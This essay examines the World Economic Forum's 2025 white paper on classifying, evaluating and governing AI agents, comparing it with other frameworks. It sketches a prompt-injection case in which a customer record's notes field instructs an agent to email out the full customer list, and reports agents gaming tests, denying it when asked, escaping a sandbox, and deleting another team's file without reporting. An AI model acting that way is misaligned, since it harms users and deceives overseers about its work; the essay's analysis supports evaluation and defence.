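# The World Economic Forum's "AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance" (2025)

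## What the paper is and how it describes an AI agent

*AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance* is a World Economic Forum white paper of about thirty pages on how organisations should classify, test and oversee AI agents. The Forum, a Swiss-based organisation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, published it with the consultancy Capgemini on 27 November 2025. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal using software tools. The agents in the paper usually have a large language model at their core. An agent can look up an address, write an email and send it, whereas a chatbot drafts the email for someone to send.

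"AI Agents in Action" is mainly for adopters, its term for the people in an organisation who buy, deploy and use an AI system. The provider is the organisation or person that supplies the system. The paper is non-binding guidance. It builds on general AI frameworks from the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization, and adds material specific to agents.

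The first contributors listed are Benjamin Cedric Larsen, who leads AI safety initiatives at the Forum, and five Capgemini employees: Olivier Denti, Jason DePerro, Jeanne Heuré, Raymond Millward and Efi Raili. They drew on meetings, workshops and interviews with the Safe Systems and Technologies working group of the Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which brings together chief science officers and AI producers. The acknowledgements name about seventy people from other organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Huawei and Tencent. Others come from the consultancies EY, PwC and Boston Consulting Group, universities such as MIT and Stanford, and safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI. Few of the companies mainly buy agents (Zurich Insurance and the financial group Old Mutual are two), which is odd for a paper that addresses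 buyers. According to the disclaimer, the findings need not represent the views of the Forum or of all its members and partners, so a company named in the acknowledgements does not necessarily endorse the framework.

Capgemini also has a commercial stake in the subject. Its *Agentic AI* page advertises "Agentic AI for Enterprise" and the firm's investment in the OpenAI Deployment Company. Capgemini helps clients install agents, so it gains when they conclude that they can do so safely with enough expert process, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

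The paper is the second of three from the World Economic Forum on AI agents. The first, *Navigating the AI Frontier* (16 December 2024), is a primer that traces the development of agents from simple rule-based programs to current systems. The third, *AI Agents in Action: A Playbook for Trusted Adoption, Authorization and Scaling* (26 May 2026), turns the 2025 paper's concepts into a written authorization for each agent deployment.

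### How many organisations use agents

*AI Agents in Action* relies on one statistic to explain why it is being published now. The World Economic Forum's web page says 82% of executives plan to adopt agents within one to three years, while the paper's introduction says 82% of organisations do. Both figures come from *Harnessing the value of generative AI* (2024), a survey by the Capgemini Research Institute, the in-house think tank of the paper's co-publisher, Capgemini.

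Capgemini's *Organizations report a four-fold increase in the deployment of generative AI* (2024), the press release for that survey, describes a sample of 1,100 executives at director level or above, in 14 countries, all at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The result on agents covers only 981 organisations, because the Capgemini Research Institute left out the public sector and organisations that had not begun exploring generative AI. Of the 981, 10% were already using agents, 52% planned to within the next year, 30% in two to three years, and 7% had no plans. The 82% is the sum of the 52% and the 30%. The survey defined an agent as technology that functions independently and executes complex workflows with little direct human oversight. That is a demanding definition for mid-2024, and some of the 10% may have been thinking of something simpler.

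"Organisations" is the more accurate wording, since each executive answered for one employer. But readers of either version would not learn that the figure covers large private companies already interested in the technology. The survey was conducted in May and June 2024, about seventeen months before the paper came out in November 2025, so "the next one to three years" starts in mid-2024.

Part of the actual period covered by the plans has already passed, and adoption has fallen well short of them. If the 52% that planned to adopt agents had done so, about six in ten of these organisations would have been using them by mid-2025. In a 2025 survey of 1,500 executives, Capgemini found that 2% of organisations had deployed agents at scale, 12% had done so at partial scale and 23% were running pilots, a total of 37% even if pilots count as use. The two surveys had different samples, but Capgemini's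 should, if anything, overstate adoption, because every organisation in it had already started to explore agents, according to its subsidiary Sogeti.

Another consultancy, McKinsey, has a better figure for actual use in 2026. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Use in one function is still far from use throughout a company. In finance, the Capgemini Research Institute's *Financial institutions accelerate transition to multi-agent AI in drive for bottom-line value* (2026) reports that 59% of firms were piloting or deploying systems of several cooperating agents, but only 10% were coordinating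 them across the whole enterprise.

### The comparison with employees

"AI Agents in Action" (2025) argues in its introduction that the usual ways of governing software are not enough for agents, and most of the rest of the paper depends on this argument. Companies usually rely on access control (who may open which system) and reliability checks (whether the program runs as specified). An agent can pass both and still do damage. For example, it can log in with valid credentials, run without a technical fault, and email the wrong customer because it misread the request. The paper's own examples of what older governance misses include agents that pursue a goal other than the intended one, agents whose behaviour drifts over time, and agents that fail to coordinate with each other.

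*AI Agents in Action* proposes treating an agent like a new employee, who starts with few permissions and earns more by performing well. The agent is first tested on cases with known right answers. It then works with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens, and it gets more autonomy only after it has proved reliable. Throughout, it follows the principle of least privilege, with only the access its task requires. In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen extends the analogy to a "resume" that sets out an agent's capabilities before anyone "onboards" it.

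Six months later, the World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook limited the comparison to structure, because agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and reputational incentive, and governance has to make up for what is missing. These are big gaps, because much of what keeps an employee with broad permissions honest lies outside the permission system, such as the risk of losing her job, her reputation or a lawsuit. An agent faces none of these risks, so its conduct depends entirely on technical controls and the people who answer for it.

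The playbook also notes, for a different purpose, that many of an organisation's agents may run on the same underlying model, so a single flaw in that model can affect all of them at once. This further weakens the comparison with employees, who rarely fail that way. A good record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a person, since someone can replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name or permissions. The agent would have to lose at least some of its earned trust each time that happens.

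### One request through three layers

"AI Agents in Action" (2025) divides an agent's software into an application layer, an orchestration layer and a reasoning layer. For example, suppose a sales employee types, "Change this customer's phone number and email her a confirmation."

The application layer receives the request through a screen or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and turns it into structured input. It also holds the company's rules, for example that only account managers may edit contact details.

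The orchestration layer selects the tools, puts the steps in order, and can hand parts of the work to specialised sub-agents. According to the paper, most agents have such sub-agents, so even "one" agent functions as a system of several. For each step, the orchestration layer calls on the reasoning layer, which holds the models. A large language model might work out that the record has to change before the confirmation email goes out, and write the email. A simple rule is enough to check that the new phone number has the right number of digits.

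The reasoning layer only produces an output, such as "update this record, field: phone". The orchestration layer turns that output into a change in the database. Once the database confirms the change, the cycle runs again for the email, and the application layer reports back to the employee. This division matters for governance because nobody can fully predict what a language model will output, but the organisation decides which outputs the software around the model can carry out.

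(By the test in the 2026 playbook, this particular request hardly needs an agent. If someone can fix all the steps in advance, the World Economic Forum classes the job as automation. An agent earns its place when the employee can describe the goal but not the steps, as with "sort out this customer's complaint".)

### The protocols, and the ways in that they open

The agent needs one connection to the database and another to the mail system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises connections between agents and tools. The agent acts as a client, and each tool sits behind a server that accepts requests in a common format. In the example, one client sends the new phone number to the database's server, which makes the change and confirms it, and a second client passes the email to the messaging server. Ten agents and twenty tools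 could need two hundred custom integrations, but with a shared protocol each agent and each tool needs one adapter, or thirty in total.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents with other agents. Each agent has an agent card, a structured description of its identity, capabilities and skills, so that other agents can find it and delegate work to it. If the customer also wanted a delivery moved, the sales agent could find the courier company's agent and pass the task on. If the courier charged a fee, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google released in September 2025, would let the sales agent pay it within limits the user had set, and would keep an audit trail.

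Each of these connections also gives attackers a way in. An agent that uses MCP and A2A takes in text from databases, mailboxes and other companies' agents, and an attacker may have tampered with any of them. Each connection also adds an identity that someone can fake or steal. The World Economic Forum therefore advises adopters to treat every interaction as untrusted by default and to verify identity, permissions and context before granting access.

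Identity checks alone will not stop prompt injection, an attack that "AI Agents in Action" mentions but does not define. The attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are instructions.

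Suppose the notes field of the customer's record contains an instruction to email the full customer list to an outside address. The record comes from the company's verified server, and the agent has valid access to both the database and the mail system, so every identity check passes. Least privilege limits the harm here. An agent that can open only the record it is working on, and can email only the address on file, cannot send the list.

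### How the four parts fit together

The framework has four parts, and each provides input for the next. Classification describes the agent along seven dimensions, including autonomy and authority. For the sales agent, that description would include write access to customer records and permission to send email. Evaluation tests the agent in conditions close to its real work to produce evidence, such as how often it edits the wrong record. Risk assessment uses the description and the evidence to judge how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Leaking a customer list, for example, is worse than entering a wrong phone number because it is harder to correct. Governance uses those judgements to set safeguards and decide who is accountable.

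"AI Agents in Action" recommends that all four continue after launch, because the agent and its surroundings change, and that providers and adopters share the work. An adopter can observe the agent in its own workflows but depends on the provider for documentation, specifications of the model and system, and information about performance and risk.

The paper has no separate list of open problems and instead raises them as they come up. It calls interoperability "a key challenge" in the middle of the pages on protocols, and mentions the difficulty of setting clear risk thresholds just after a table of risk-assessment steps.

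## How the paper classifies agents

The World Economic Forum divides the seven dimensions of its classification into two groups. Function, role, predictability, autonomy and authority describe the agent itself, while use case and environment describe its operational context.

For function and use case, assessors describe in their own words what the agent does and in which domain. The other five are scales with named endpoints and no defined steps in between. The table shows all seven, with the values for the paper's worked example, a robot vacuum cleaner.

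| Dimension | What it describes | Form | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The tasks the agent performs | Free description | Indoor navigation and floor cleaning |
| Role | The breadth of those tasks | Specialist to generalist | Specialist |
| Predictability | How far the same input leads to the same behaviour | Deterministic to non-deterministic | Deterministic |
| Autonomy | How far the agent decides for itself when and how to act towards a goal | Low to high | Medium |
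| Authority | The actions the agent may take | Low (read-only access) to high (full administrative control) | Low |
| Use case | The domain in which the agent works | Free description | Home vacuuming |
| Environment | How uncertain and changeable the surroundings are | Simple to complex | Moderate |

"Role" here means the breadth of an agent's work, which is confusing because the word usually refers to a job. An agent that only prepares tax returns is a specialist, while a personal assistant that schedules meetings, drafts email and searches the web is a generalist.

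Environment has the most detailed definition, which draws on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An environment is simple if the agent has complete information, outcomes are predictable, each episode is independent of the last, conditions stay the same, the number of possible actions is finite and no other actor matters. A bank's fraud-detection agent works in an environment that meets almost none of these criteria. The agent sees transactions but not the intentions behind them, fraudsters keep changing their methods, and each case affects how it judges the next. But the World Economic Forum gives no rule for combining the six criteria into one rating, so an environment that is simple in three ways and complex in three could fall almost anywhere on the scale.

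### The vacuum cleaner, and autonomy versus automation

Most of the vacuum cleaner's values are easy to accept. It does one job, it can only sense, move and clean, and a home is a fairly stable place with the occasional moving obstacle.

The World Economic Forum rates the machine's predictability as deterministic but adds that the machine "may follow unspecified routes". Both can be true. The machine is deterministic if its software always reacts in the same way to the same sensor readings. But a chair that someone has moved since yesterday changes the readings and therefore the route, so the owner may still be unable to predict where the machine will go next.

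The autonomy rating depends on a distinction between autonomy and automation. An automated system, such as a washing machine, reliably executes predefined functions, while an autonomous one has some choice about what to do. The vacuum cleaner gets a "medium" because it works independently, but only within the mapped areas of the home. However, the paper also describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent can "define and pursue objectives". The rating looks too high by that definition, since the owner sets the objective and the vacuum cleaner chooses only its route.

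### Autonomy and authority as separate choices

The classification's best idea is to treat autonomy and authority as separate design choices rather than fixed properties of an agent. An organisation can set both when it assesses the agent and adjust them while the agent is running.

It is easy to find agents that are high on one and low on the other. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Nobody has to approve its steps, and a supervisor only reads the output and watches for exceptions, but the agent cannot change any official record. They also describe an agent that can update a database or send a formal notification, but only when a human operator triggers each step. (They use "agency" for what an agent can perceive and affect, which is close to authority.)

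Separating autonomy from authority gives a company two ways to respond when something goes wrong without replacing the model. If a sales agent starts sending bad emails, the company can lower its autonomy by requiring a person to approve each one, or lower its authority by removing its permission to send, so that it only writes drafts.

An agent's autonomy and authority still affect each other. Safin and Balta argue that more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct mistakes, so a more autonomous agent needs narrower authority to work reliably. They support this with a sketch and examples, not measurements, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong in general. A company that sets autonomy and authority separately could easily end up with a combination nobody would have approved.

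### A test case: refunds of $50 and $5,000

An online shop might use a language-model agent that reads complaints, looks up orders, decides whether customers should get refunds, and pays up to $50 without asking anyone. Its function is to decide on and pay refunds, and its use case is retail customer service. It is a specialist, and it is non-deterministic because a language model may decide the same case differently a second time. The other three values are open to argument.

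The refund agent's autonomy could be medium, like the vacuum cleaner's, because it works independently within limits set by someone else. But the World Economic Forum's example of full autonomy is a customer service agent that automates interactions, resolves queries and personalises responses using a company's knowledge base. The refund agent does about as much and also pays out money, so another assessor could reasonably put its autonomy at the top of the scale. Its authority could be low because it has only one payment function, or medium because that function moves money. Whether an assessor calls its environment simple will depend on whether they think of the tidy order database or of customers who lie.

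Now the shop raises the limit to $5,000. Function, role, predictability, autonomy and use case stay the same. The environment may become a little more complex, since larger refunds attract more fraud. Authority should rise, but its scale runs from read-only access to full administrative control, and the agent has the same kind of access as before. The rating will rise if the assessor counts a $5,000 payment as a new action, but not if the assessor looks only at system permissions. Either way, the possible loss grows a hundredfold, from $500 to $50,000 a day if the agent wrongly pays ten refunds a day at the limit.

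Two assessors would therefore probably agree on an agent's function, role, predictability and use case, but could easily disagree on its autonomy, authority and environment. That is a problem because the paper uses these three to decide how much oversight an agent needs. Even the vacuum cleaner, which is about the easiest case to classify, shows a hint of this disagreement. The paper calls its environment moderate, while Larsen, the paper's lead author, called it "relatively simple" a few days later. The difference doesn't matter much, since he was contrasting the vacuum cleaner with a personal assistant.

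### Weaknesses and replies

One problem with the paper's autonomy scale is that its levels are not defined. The paper compares it with the 0 to 5 scale for driving automation but describes only the two ends. The driving scale works because its levels are defined. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that sets out the scale, a system at Levels 3 to 5 performs the complete driving task, which clearly separates Level 3 from Level 2. The comparison is also odd because the driving scale measures automation, which the paper has just distinguished from autonomy. The standard has treated "autonomous" as a deprecated term from the start, according to SAE Update (2022), the standards body's magazine.

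The World Economic Forum suggests that organisations establish levels, but general-purpose levels are also possible. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reproduce a version of the driving automation scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted to AI agents in 2025. It runs from a single automated task, with the rest under direct oversight, to all tasks with no oversight. The best argument against a general scale is that driving is one task and agents do thousands, so levels that suit a vacuum cleaner might be useless to a bank. But if every company invents its own levels, a buyer learns very little from a provider's "medium" rating.

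Predictability hardly separates the agents that the paper is mainly about, because nearly all language-model agents fall towards the non-deterministic end. A deterministic agent can also be unreliable, for example by paying the wrong customer every time. Lassiter and Bent call getting the same results under identical conditions "consistency", which is close to what the paper means by predictability. They use "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and "robustness" for whether it still succeeds when conditions change.

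"AI Agents in Action" uses the example of a refund agent that can confirm that a returned item has arrived, restock it and refund the customer. On some attempts it does all three, and on others it only pays. The order also matters, because if the agent pays first and then stops, the shop may have refunded an item that never came back. A single mark for "non-deterministic" doesn't show which steps the agent might skip or in what order it takes them. Classification comes before testing, and the mark at least gives an adopter a reason to run each test several times. But anyone who buys a language-model agent should do that anyway, whatever the rest of its profile looks like.

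The largest gap, as the refund limit shows, is that no dimension covers the stakes of an action or whether it can be reversed. The paper considers severity in the next step, risk assessment, but a shop that raises its refund limit gets the same seven values, so nothing prompts it to assess the risk again. Adding a dimension for reversibility alone would not be enough. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it, and put payments at their highest level of agency because they are costly to undo. Their scale rates a $50 refund and a $5,000 refund the same, so the classification would also have to include the amount.

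The classification can be defended against all of these objections as a profile for discussion rather than a score, since the World Economic Forum never adds the values up. If an engineer marks the refund agent's autonomy as medium and a risk manager marks it as high, they have found something to settle before launch, which is arguably the whole purpose. This defence supports asking the seven questions, but it works less well for the scales. The paper also ties its levels of governance to the profile, so two teams that rate the same agent differently could give it different safeguards. A simple remedy would be to write the relevant fact next to each mark, such as "pays refunds up to $50 without approval".

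### Other ways to classify agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by what the user has to do. It came out in June 2025, five months before the World Economic Forum's paper. Here are its five levels, with the refund agent as the example and a shop clerk as the user.

| User's role | How the work is divided | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The clerk decides on the refund and asks the agent to look up the order |
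| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the clerk writes to the customer |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks the clerk how generous to be about a damaged item |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent prepares the refund and the clerk approves it |
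| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent pays and the clerk reads the log |

Two assessors are more likely to agree here because they can look at what the clerk does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the same five levels to describe autonomy.

It does not fit the shop perfectly, though. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, and the shop would not want the customer to approve the refund. The roles only make sense if "user" means the person who supervises the agent. The levels also leave out the amount of money involved. An approver should see the consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to identify them. A dollar limit solves this for refunds,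 but there is no such simple rule for an agent that does many different things.

The proposed test for assigning a level starts with no help from the user and adds more until the agent succeeds often enough. It therefore measures how much help the agent needs, which depends mostly on its capability. This is a further problem because the main point of the scheme is that a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy.

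The 2025 paper defines autonomy as an agent's "capacity" to decide, but then calls it a design choice. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, avoid this confusion in *Separating Capability from Permission* by rating what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Capability runs from C1 (it returns results when someone calls it) to C5 (it can run an entire operation). Permission runs from A1 (a person does the work and calls on the agent) to A5 (people only set policies). An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can be given, because more freedom doesn't make a weak agent competent. The team then lowers the allowed level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the application needs a redesign.

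One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervisor agent passes each request to sub-agents that locate the gap, work out the cause and start a repair job. Each sub-agent rates C3, but together they plan and carry out a multi-step job, so the whole system rates C4. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data further along. Another system advises engineers on oil-field equipment. It rates C3 but stays at A2, where it can only give advice, because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

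This scheme would probably give different answers for the refund agent at $50 and $5,000, because the shop has to ask whether the risk is acceptable. But the answer comes from ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaire, and other companies need their own. The evidence so far comes from two systems at one company, and Zheng and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much assessors' judgements vary. The 2025 paper is also better than their allowed levels in one respect, which is that the levels combine independence and powers in a single number. This makes it hard to place an agent like the legislation scanner, which works on its own with a person only monitoring it, but has very little power.

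Lassiter and Bent aim instead to collect criteria for what makes something an agent and ways of measuring them. Their five dimensions are environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (whether the system stays consistent in its memory, context and intent). Because none of these is authority, the compendium would help the shop choose tests but not a refund limit. It also presents four autonomy scales, each measuring something different: how much of the work the system performs, the part the AI plays, the part the user plays, and who must approve an action. Readers therefore need to know which scale a "level 4" rating comes from to interpret it.

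### The new definitions of 2026

The World Economic Forum reworded its definitions in the 2026 playbook, which defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue an objective, sets its sub-goals and acts without real-time human direction. Autonomy no longer includes defining the objective, which makes the vacuum cleaner's "medium" rating for autonomy easier to defend.

Authority now includes the right to represent the organisation and, with its explicit permission, to make binding commitments. The older examples of tools, databases and transactions could miss a refund agent that has no access to payments but can still promise a customer $5,000 in writing. The shop may have to honour that promise.

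The most useful addition is the consequential event, an output with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. The adopter lists these events in a register, noting why each one matters, whether it is reversible, and who must approve it. The adopter also sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The shop could permit refunds up to $50, make larger ones conditional on a clerk's approval, and prohibit changes to a customer's bank details. The classification now records both the higher limit and the fact that one agent can have different amounts of freedom for different actions.

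However, the definition of a consequential event is very broad. It includes customer-facing interactions, so almost every message the refund agent sends could count, and a clerk who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. The World Economic Forum still defines no levels of autonomy and leaves each organisation to decide how large a payment must be before a person has to look at it.

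## How the paper tests agents and assesses their risks

The World Economic Forum proposes testing an agent in four stages to gather evidence that it works, because a classification only describes the agent.

Testing begins with a capability screening, which checks whether the agent can reason, plan and use tools. The agent then works on realistic tasks in a sandbox, a test environment where its actions cannot affect live systems. In controlled deployment, it joins a real workflow under close monitoring, and people check its decisions against human or established ones. It is fully deployed only after it has proved reliable, and it still needs defined human oversight and a fallback in case it fails. Throughout, an audit log records what the agent did and why.

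The order is sensible because the agent meets harder conditions only after it has handled easier ones. But no stage has a pass mark, so each organisation decides for itself what counts as reliable. The World Economic Forum also describes the path as "provider-focused", although the last two stages take place in the adopter's workflow, so a provider can hardly run them alone.

### Seven metrics for a coding co-pilot

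The World Economic Forum uses a coding co-pilot, an agent that helps developers write and debug software, as its worked example for evaluation. It describes the tests only in general terms, so the right-hand column below shows one way to make the metrics concrete.

| Metric | What a software team could measure |
|---|---|
| Task success rate | The share of bugs that the co-pilot really fixes |
| Completion time | The time from request to accepted fix, including the developer's review |
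| Error types | Whether bad code crashes, gives wrong results or opens a security hole |
| Tool call success | Whether the co-pilot opens the right files and runs the right tests |
| Throughput | The number of accepted fixes per day |
| Robustness against edge cases | What it does when two parts of the code contradict each other |
| User trust | Whether developers find it reliable and useful |

Some of these measures can mislead. A tool call can run without an error and still be the wrong call. Lassiter and Bent describe a stricter test, in which a response counts as correct only if every tool and setting matches the right answer, or if the agent made no call when none was needed. High user trust can also be a problem, because developers who trust the co-pilot may review its code less carefully and let more bugs through.

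After launch, the team logs the co-pilot's work to catch falling performance, unusual tool use and regressions (tasks it used to get right and now gets wrong).

### Who can build the tests

The World Economic Forum notes that the most accurate evidence about an agent comes from the adopter's own workplace, but adopters often lack the resources to design thorough tests. It recommends that they work with providers. Providers can help because they know their systems best, but they also want to sell them.

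The cost of a test depends on its purpose. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that to measure the best models, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than $1 million. Few adopters need a test on that scale. A company that wants to try the co-pilot could take 50 bugs that its developers fixed last year, restore the broken code, and count how many the co-pilot fixes. If the code is private, the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

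Evaluators may not yet be able to save more money by having an AI model design the tests. The evaluation nonprofit METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Public benchmarks are cheaper, and the paper names three. AgentBench tests agents in interactive environments such as web browsing and games. SWE-bench tests whether they can resolve reported problems in open-source software, and HCAST compares them with human developers on programming and similar tasks. The World Economic Forum warns that such benchmarks use fixed tasks and rarely capture unclear goals or changing workflows.

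HCAST also became part of a measure that people still use, the 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, timed human experts on HCAST and other tasks, and defined a model's horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a capability screening is poor evidence about models released a year later.

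The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the newest result of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

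The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

### Why one success rate is not enough

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that a company can leave it alone for 27 hours. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports that METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%.

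Reliability also falls quickly when several steps must all succeed. Suppose the co-pilot fixes 90% of bugs and a software release depends on eight fixes. If the runs are independent, the chance that all eight work is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With a 99% success rate, it is 92%. For a 90% chance that all eight work, the co-pilot needs to fix about 98.7% of bugs, and the team would need roughly 230 test runs without a failure to be 95% confident that it does.

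The runs may not be independent, though. The co-pilot might always fix nine kinds of bug and always fail on a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its success rate is still 90%, but it would fail on all eight of eight bugs of the tenth kind. Repeating each test several times shows whether the agent fails a task sometimes or every time. If it fails only sometimes, a second attempt or an automatic check may be enough. If it fails every time, the team should not give the agent that task.

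None of the seven metrics measures consistency across runs. The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook requires "repeatable performance across runs" before release but doesn't specify how many runs. Other researchers have begun to test agents on sequences of tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that can stand alone or form a chain, using longer chains to represent longer jobs. Chained tasks are closer to how a company would use an agent, since a mistake in an early step can spoil the later ones.

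### Agents that cheat on tests

All these figures are reliable only if an agent that passes a test has actually done the task. A co-pilot that can't fix a bug might instead edit the test that detects it so that the test passes. The success rate, completion time and tool calls would then all look good. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task while violating the task's purpose.

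The 2025 paper's section on evaluation does not cover agents that cheat or behave differently when tested. This is a serious omission, and the evidence was already public. Five months earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code but disavowed such tricks when asked. METR also checked whether GPT-5 was deliberately doing badly in tests, which could hide dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this was unlikely, but the check found many cases of cheating.

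The evidence has grown since then. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. The wording of the task can also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round.

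Even a sandbox may fail to contain an agent. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA gives Gray Swan's figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The rates for Google's models alone range from 8% to 63%, so an adopter needs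 the figure for the exact model it is buying.

The cheating can do damage beyond a false score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A test that only measured free space would have counted this as a success.

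The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook fills part of the gap. It tells adopters to account for the possibility of deceptive behaviour when they test an agent in a sandbox. It also tells them to watch after launch for deliberate underperformance in evaluations and attempts to influence what supervisors see, and to contain the agent immediately if they find either. However, it doesn't explain how to detect these behaviours.

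Other researchers offer some methods. Human and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to record whether an agent takes them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns eight recurring flaws in benchmarks into a checklist for test designers and uses coding agents to search for exploits.

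A team testing the co-pilot could start more simply by storing the tests where the co-pilot can't edit them, keeping a second set hidden from the co-pilot, and reading some of the logs from successful runs. The last step is easy to forget, since people usually open logs only after a failure.

### The five risk steps, applied to a driverless car

The World Economic Forum follows evaluation with a five-step risk assessment. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that drives entirely without human control.

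The first step is to define the context. The assessors establish where the vehicle will drive and which laws apply. They also choose scales for likelihood and impact and decide how much risk they will accept.

Next they identify the risks and list them in a register. A sensor could fail, data could drift, an attacker could interfere with the vehicle, or it could fail to coordinate with other vehicles or road infrastructure. Any of these could cause a loss of steering or braking and then a collision.

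The assessors then analyse each risk. They estimate, for example, how often a sensor failure leads to a braking failure, and how severe the injuries, deaths or legal consequences would be. They use test results for both estimates. In the fourth step, evaluation, they compare the scores with the criteria from the first step, rank the risks and decide which are tolerable.

The last step is to manage the risks by avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting them. For the vehicle, the measures include backup sensors, anomaly detection, real-time incident reporting, and less autonomy or authority. The backup sensors should differ in type, since low sun can blind two identical cameras at once. The residual risk, which remains after these safeguards, determines whether the vehicle can move to wider deployment or needs more controls.

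### Scores without weights

The World Economic Forum says the vehicle's risk scores should combine likelihood and impact and be "weighted according to the vehicle's autonomy and authority levels". It gives neither the weights nor a formula. The weights can change the ranking only if they differ between risks, because a single weight would multiply every score by the same factor.

In this invented example, the autonomy weight applies to risks from the vehicle's own decisions, and the authority weight applies to risks from someone misusing its controls. Likelihood and impact range from 1 to 5.

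| Invented risk | Likelihood × impact | Autonomy weight 1.5, authority weight 1.2 | Autonomy weight 1.2, authority weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle decides to enter a closed road | 3 × 4 = 12 | 18 | 14.4 |
| The vehicle obeys a forged command | 2 × 5 = 10 | 12 | 15 |

The closed road is the bigger risk with the first pair of weights and the forged command is with the second, even though the vehicle is the same. A company with money to fix only one problem would therefore be using made-up weights to choose which one.

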